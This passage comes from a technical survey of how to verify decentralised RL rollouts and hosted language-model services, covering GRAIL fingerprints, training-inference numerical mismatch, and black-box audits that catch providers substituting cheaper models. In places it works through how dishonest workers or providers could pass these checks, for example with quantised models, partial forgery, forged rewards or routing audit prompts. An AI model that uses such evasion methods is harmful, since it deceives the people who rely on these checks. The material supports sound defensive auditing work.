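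Spreading the training itself over strangers' machines calls for different checks. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) placed trusted machines between the workers that hold successive layers. These machines compare each worker's activations and gradients with a running average of earlier ones instead of repeating the work. They used this method to train models with up to 4 billion weights on up to 176 workers. It caught the most damaging attacks more often than weak ones. It assumes that honest workers hold the first and last layers. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random spot checks here because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. With rollouts, by contrast, the trainer can wait for the check before using the data.

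Prime Intellect planned to use the SYNTHETIC-2 problems for its next distributed training run. Grail, Templar Research's network, still used untrusted workers in the experiments that Miahi and Belilovsky published in 2026. Its workers were anonymous volunteers who did not disclose their hardware, while the trainer was centrally controlled. Grail found these workers through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. The website Own Your Mind reports that Covenant AI, the company behind grail, left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused Bittensor's founder of keeping sole control.

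### The GRAIL proof

Grail's main check is a fingerprint that its developers call the GRAIL proof. It takes 4 bytes per token, half as much as TOPLOC. It works as follows:

1. For each token, the worker takes the 32 entries of the activation that are furthest from zero.
2. It rounds each entry to a level on a logarithmic scale, which gives a whole number $b_i$ between −15 and 15.
3. It multiplies these numbers by random whole numbers $r_i$ between −127 and 127, which both parties get from a shared source, and adds the results:

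$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i b_i$$

4. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model, computes the same sum for 16 tokens, and accepts the worker's sums if they are close enough. The tolerance starts at 50 and increases for later tokens, where more numerical drift has built up.

On a logarithmic scale, the levels are further apart for large values, so noise proportional to a value's size seldom changes its level. If each level covered a doubling, for example, 4.1 and 7.9 would be on the same level, but noise could still move a value from 7.9 to 8.1, which is on the next one. A change of one level in $b_i$ shifts the sum by the size of $r_i$, which can be as much as 127, so the tolerance has to allow for such shifts.

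Miahi and Belilovsky credit the method with about 148 bits of security. Templar Research explains the calculation. The largest possible sum is 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960, so there are 121,921 whole numbers that a sum could equal, counting negative ones and zero. With a tolerance of 100, the verifier accepts 201 of them. The chance of guessing right for all 16 tokens is therefore

$$\left(\frac{201}{121{,}921}\right)^{16} \approx 2^{-148}$$

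The 148 bits belong to the 16 tokens together, since a single 4-byte fingerprint has only 32 bits.

This calculation assumes that every sum is equally likely, but a sum of 32 random terms is usually much closer to zero than to its maximum. If the $r_i$ are uniformly random and every $b_i$ is as large as possible, the standard deviation is only about 6,250. A worker that always sends zero would then pass for one token about 1.3% of the time. For 16 independent tokens, that gives about 100 bits, and fewer if the $b_i$ are smaller, but blind guessing still has almost no chance of passing.

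Instead of guessing, a real cheater might run a 4-bit version of the model, whose activations are close to the right ones. If its sums fell within the tolerance for 90% of tokens, it would pass on all 16 checked tokens about 19% of the time. Security therefore depends on how often altered models pass, which only experiments can show. A worker could also falsify only some of the fingerprints. If 5% were false, a random choice of 16 tokens would include none of them 44% of the time.

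Like TOPLOC's fingerprints, the proof does not show which model wrote the text. Templar Research found some workers who used the right model only for prefill and others who wrote answers into their responses. It therefore added a check on the probabilities that the right model assigns to the submitted tokens. The most useful measure was the 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the probabilities fall below. The verifier checks the start of each response separately because workers hid answers there.

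This second check sometimes flags honest rollouts, so a worker fails only if a large share of its sample looks suspicious. A worker that fails the GRAIL proof gets an immediate ban of about two hours, since Templar Research reports almost no false positives for that proof.

Grail's payment scheme also makes shortcuts attractive. A worker's score depends on the fourth power of its share of all valid rollouts, which discourages it from posing as several smaller workers. A small worker that produced 1.5 times as many rollouts by abandoning long answers would get about five times the score.

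The check also comes too late to keep a bad rollout out of training. Grail works in periods of about six minutes, and the trainer uses each period's rollouts while the verifiers are still checking them. The trainer accepts these rollouts only from workers with a good record. Templar Research says one period of bad rollouts did not destabilise training in its experiments.

A model with 1.5 billion weights trained with this system improved from 12.7% to 47.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its learning curve was close to that of an ordinary training run with fresh rollouts, but Templar Research compared only one run of each.

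### Numerical noise in honest training

Even when a developer owns every machine, rollouts don't quite match the trainer, because the program that generates the text and the one that computes the updates use different kernels. vLLM's developers explain in a 2025 post that kernels for small inference batches usually compute a sum all at once, while training kernels split the work to keep the chip busy. The same weights therefore give slightly different token probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases where even the most likely token changed.

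Many algorithms assume that training is on-policy, meaning that the current model produced the data. They compare each token's probability in the trainer with the probability the generator gave it, and ignore tokens whose ratio is too far from 1. Suppose the limit is 1.2, the generator gave a token in a good answer a probability of 0.010, and the trainer gives it 0.013. The ratio is 1.3, so the trainer ignores the token, although the weights haven't changed.

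Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a model that failed to learn a very simple task because of this mismatch. Shorter answers earned a higher reward, which a model should learn within a few steps, but the generator used bf16 and the trainer used fp32. The trainer's higher precision did not help because its results no longer matched the generator's.

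The INTELLECT-2 team found the probabilities from vLLM numerically unstable, so it recomputed them on the trainer. This keeps incorrect probability ratios out of the update, but the text was still sampled from a slightly different distribution than the trainer's.

The Thinking Machines post on batch-invariant kernels reports a test of identical arithmetic in the inference and training programs. Training became unstable when the programs used different kernels with no correction. It was stable with identical kernels, and the divergence between the two programs' probabilities was then exactly zero. It was also stable with different kernels and importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities under the two programs, so identical bits were sufficient in this test but not necessary. However, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement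 Learning* (2026) points out that the ratio for a token corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the chance of reaching the text before it.

Later results disagree about how much exact matching helps:

- Zhang, Ding and colleagues, who developed the TBIK kernels, also reached zero divergence and got higher rewards than with ordinary or merely batch-invariant kernels.
- Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, matched the kernels for a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. Each training step took 25% longer, and rewards did not improve noticeably over 50 steps.
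- Jiang also cites a run by the company Fireworks with the model GLM-5.2. The divergence was only about 0.013, but the trainer discarded roughly 45% of tokens and rewards collapsed around step 20. A run with identical bits stayed stable.
- *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is not a fixed numerical error but grows as training becomes unstable. Lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly became longer stabilised training and kept the mismatch small.

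These findings are compatible if small numerical differences do harm only when training amplifies them. A lower learning rate would then limit the amplification, and identical kernels would remove the differences. Jiang's run may have been too short or too stable for amplification to happen.

The Fireworks run is also relevant to verification with a tolerance, because the differences between honest machines that such a check accepts can disrupt training. A rollout that passes is therefore not guaranteed to be safe to train on. Identical kernels would solve both the verification problem and the training problem, but Jiang tested them on a single machine with eight H100s, not on a mixed fleet of volunteers' GPUs.

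### Rewards, tools and environments

Fingerprints and sampling checks test the text of a rollout, not its reward. In INTELLECT-2, the workers themselves ran the tests on generated code, and the published check on rewards tests only whether they are within limits. So a worker could report a reward of 1 for an answer that failed. If it did this once in the earlier group of 16, the wrong answer's advantage would rise from −0.58 to 1.48, and each correct answer's would fall from 1.73 to 1.48.

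Grail's verifiers recompute the rewards of the rollouts they sample and check that the worker used the assigned prompt. Recomputing the reward takes little compute for mathematics, where a program compares the answer with a known solution. For code, the verifier has to run the tests again.

Better scores after training are weak evidence that the rewards were honest. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, 2025) found that some Qwen models improve greatly even with random rewards, though other model families often don't. On MATH-500, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gained 24.6 points with correct rewards, 21.2 when only wrong answers earned a reward, and 15.8 with random rewards (Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*). INTELLECT-2 and grail both trained models from the Qwen family.

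Verification is harder when the model uses tools. When a model searches the web or runs a program, the result enters the rollout as text that the model reads but does not write. The verifier feeds the same text to its own copy of the model, so the activations match even if the worker forged the result. To detect the forgery, the verifier has to repeat the tool call, and a web page may have changed in the meantime. The trainer could run the tools itself, but then every tool call would have to go through the developer's own machines.

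## Checking a service from outside, without the provider's help

Most customers of a language model service receive only text. The provider doesn't send an activation fingerprint, agree on a seed or keep a record that an outsider could replay. A verifier can still collect answers and test whether the promised model would plausibly have written them. The check can be stricter if the service also returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens or accepts requests at temperature zero, because the verifier can then replay each token choice on its own copy of the model.

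### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model:

1. The verifier chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten randomly sampled answers to each from both sources.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same character.
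3. It averages these counts within the trusted answers ($k_{PP}$), within the service's answers ($k_{QQ}$) and between the two sets ($k_{PQ}$), and computes

$$D = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

4. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes $D$, to see how large $D$ gets by chance.

If both sources run the same model, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to zero. If the averages are 20, 22 and 18, $D$ is 6.

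In simulations with a 5% false positive rate, the test had a median power (the chance of flagging a service that really differs) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every swap of one model for another, except swaps between Llama models, of which it detected about three quarters.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest and still flagged 11 services. Perplexity failed on every model tested, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

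A provider could notice the same prompt arriving ten times and route those requests to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by using ordinary user prompts and requesting only one answer to each. For each of 100 prompts, the verifier also generates 100 answers with its own copy of the model. It scores every answer by ranking each token among the model's likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those ranks.

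The verifier then ranks the service's answer by score against its own 100 answers. An answer that scores higher than 37 of them gets a percentile of 0.37. If the models are the same, the percentiles from all the prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over providers who replace anywhere from none to all of their answers. The average was 39 to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, but only 5 to 13% for 8-bit versions. Since the test also flags 5% of honest services, a power of 5% means it flagged providers who replace answers no more often than honest ones.

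Rounding differences between chips hardly affect this test. When Zhu and colleagues moved an unmodified model from an A6000 GPU to an A100, the test flagged it 6 to 9% of the time. Changing the chip alters individual answers but hardly affects how often each kind of answer appears. The same is true of switching to 8-bit weights, so the test can fail to detect that change.

Their small audit of running services also exposed a weakness in comparing characters. Gao and colleagues' character test rejected Hugging Face's Mistral 7B service every time, while the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the character test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

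### Allowing for honest settings

Both tests assume that the verifier knows the provider's temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompt, but providers seldom document these. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists 16 to 19 honest configurations for each test setting and uses thresholds that keep false positives at 5% or less under all of them. With these thresholds, adapted versions of the two earlier tests had no power against a provider who answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model.

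Their own test measures how surprising each answer is under the promised model. A token's surprisal $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the model really chose the tokens, their surprisals would have a known average $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ at each position, so the answer's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An unusual temperature or penalty shifts the scores of all the answers, while occasional substitution produces a few very high scores. The verifier first finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

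With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the answers were replaced, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. But it almost never detected the previous release of Qwen when that model ran on its developer's platform and wrote long answers with default settings. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced, it detected this substitution only 7% of the time.

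The list of honest configurations includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the test is not meant to catch quantisation. A narrower list would cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left out the five configurations with presence or repetition penalties, the test flagged the service run by Qwen's developer in 27% of short-answer audits. That service applies a presence penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

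### Comparing token probabilities

The company Inference.net runs a network of strangers' GPUs and developed a check that uses token probabilities. Singh (2025), in *LOGIC*, describes it in a post on the company's website. The worker returns the log-probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, which common inference programs can already supply. The check has three steps:

1. The verifier picks ten random positions in the generated text and computes its own list of likely tokens at each.
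2. It keeps the tokens that appear on both lists and pools their log-probabilities into two sets, the worker's and its own.
3. It applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions, and accepts the worker if the resulting p-value is at least 0.95.

Inference.net reports p-values above 0.999 for honest workers on an H100 and an RTX 4090, about 0.15 for workers using 8-bit weights, and about 0.006 for workers running a smaller model. The published experiment covers only one model that workers promised to run, Llama 3.2 3B, though the company calls the method "battle-tested".

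LOGIC's p-value threshold of 0.95 is in effect a tolerance, not an ordinary significance level. Two independent samples from the same source would have a p-value below 0.95 about 95% of the time, but honest workers score close to 1 because LOGIC compares the same tokens at the same positions. The verifier would have to calibrate the threshold for other models.

Singh also claims that LOGIC catches workers who run the promised model for prefill and one that needs less compute for decode. TOPLOC's fingerprints cover the generated tokens too, contrary to Singh's claim that it misses these workers because it checks only prefill. Karvonen and colleagues group LOGIC with activation fingerprints, and it shares their weakness that a worker can generate text with a small model and then run that text through the promised model to pass the check.

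LOGIC's check takes more computation than ten single-token computations, because the verifier has to process all the text before a late position to compute the probabilities there. LOGIC also sends 25 to 31 bytes per token, compared with about 8 for TOPLOC.

### Replaying greedy answers

At temperature zero, the verifier can use Token-DiFR without a shared seed. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public Llama 3.1 8B services and scored about 500,000 tokens per service against a 16-bit copy of the model. They also scored local versions with 8-bit weights, with an 8-bit key-value cache and with 4-bit weights, to show how each change affects the scores.

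Groq scored between the 16-bit version and the version with an 8-bit cache, which fits its advertised precision. Silicon Flow scored close to the 8-bit model it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, the fixed text that a program wraps around a user's messages. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the difference, but they did not rerun the test with a matching template.

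### Kimi K2 and its vendors

Moonshot AI, which developed the open model Kimi K2, tests other companies' Kimi K2 services by how the model behaves. *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the project page, explains that customers who choose a vendor by price and speed may overlook differences in accuracy. The test concentrates on tool calls, which are the model's requests to run a program, such as a search. In the early results that Karvonen and colleagues cite, some vendors were only 61 to 72% similar to Moonshot's own service, based on coarse statistics about these calls.

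By November 2025 the test reported two measures. One is the share of tool calls in the correct format. The other, according to EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, is an F1 score for whether the vendor's model calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's:

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{V + M}$$

Here $V$ is the number of prompts on which the vendor's model calls a tool, $M$ is the number on which Moonshot's does, and $B$ is the number on which both do. If each model calls a tool on 100 prompts, and 70 of those prompts are the same, the score is 70%. The November test used a temperature of 1.0, so even a perfect copy of Moonshot's model could choose differently on some prompts.

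An honest installation can do badly on this test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's service, which had made 1,286 tool calls without a format error. The author installed the published weights in standard vLLM and found the results "broken".

In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a successor to the test, Moonshot likewise attributes a significant portion of poor benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. It also found widespread differences between its own service and other vendors'. The successor adds long mathematics problems, which can reveal cache bugs and damage from quantisation that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests, so customers have some reason to want an independent check as well.

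### Same weights, different program

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the choice of inference program changes benchmark scores when nobody is cheating. They ran five models in six programs on one type of GPU, with the same 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. The largest gap between programs was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

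| Program | Score | Hidden default |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 78.5% | none (the reference) |
| vLLM | 78.3% | none reported |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | none reported |
| SGLang | 78.2% | none reported |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | extra start token |
| Ollama | 61.9% | extra start token and a repetition penalty |

Most of this gap comes from the programs' default settings, not from rounding. Removing the extra start token raised LMDeploy's score by 4.7 points, level with SGLang's. For Ollama, removing the penalty added 11.7 points and removing the start token added 7.4. The four programs without these defaults scored within a quarter of a point of each other.

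Numerical differences mattered more on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions. Turning off the reuse of stored prompt computations changed one Ollama score on it by 3.5 points, or seven questions. LMDeploy also broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily, depending on which part of the chip finished first. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) also found that changing the program that runs a model can significantly alter its scores under greedy decoding, and that the size of the change depends strongly on the model.

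A failed audit shows that a service differs from the reference, but not why. Before accusing a provider, a verifier should compare the chat template, start tokens, penalties and program version, then repeat the test with matching settings. If the provider won't disclose them, the verifier can try common combinations on its own copy of the model, as Mei and colleagues did.

### Anthropic's sampling bug

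A provider may not know that its own service is faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. Karvonen and colleagues treat two of these bugs as one. Thai and Chinese characters appeared in outputs because a misconfiguration gave unsuitable tokens a high probability. A separate bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

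The second bug began with a precision mismatch. Claude computed token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler for Google's TPUs converted some steps to fp32, so different parts of the program could pick different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a fault in a fast approximate search for the most likely tokens. The search returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

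The company withdrew the change from Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12. Its evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The remaining bug, which sent requests to the wrong servers, began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, far below the 5 to 25% substitution rates that Mei and colleagues tested.

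### When the weights are secret

Outsiders could not have replayed Claude's answers, because they don't have its weights. The rank test, API-TAIL, LOGIC and greedy replay all need a local copy of the model. For a closed model, the verifier can only compare the service's answers with those of another service, usually the developer's own.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask services for random digits and strings, because each model has its own biases when generating them. A classifier trained on answers from known models then estimates which model replied. When a provider replaced 30% of the answers, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false positives, counting only pairs of models different enough to test. *KBF* (2026) also takes its reference from a trusted service, by fixing which provider answers the requests.

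Zhang and colleagues' test is sensitive enough to flag honest providers too. They found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, which they attribute to quantisation and kernels. Identifying a different model is stronger evidence of substitution. They cite the shadow API audit in *Real Money, Fake Models*, where about 45.8% of services failed a fingerprint check and one that claimed to offer GPT-5 looked like the much smaller GLM-4-9B. Even this isn't conclusive, because a provider can train a weak model to imitate another's fingerprint. It could also recognise requests for random strings and send only those to the real model.

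These comparisons can expose a reseller who quietly serves a cheaper model, but not a developer who does the same, because the developer also supplies the reference answers. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not whether it was an improvement, a fault or a substitution, and it cannot detect a cheaper model that the developer served from the start. The text of a single answer also cannot prove which weights, precision or hidden instructions produced it. For that, the customer needs the developer to supply a proof or run the model on attested hardware.
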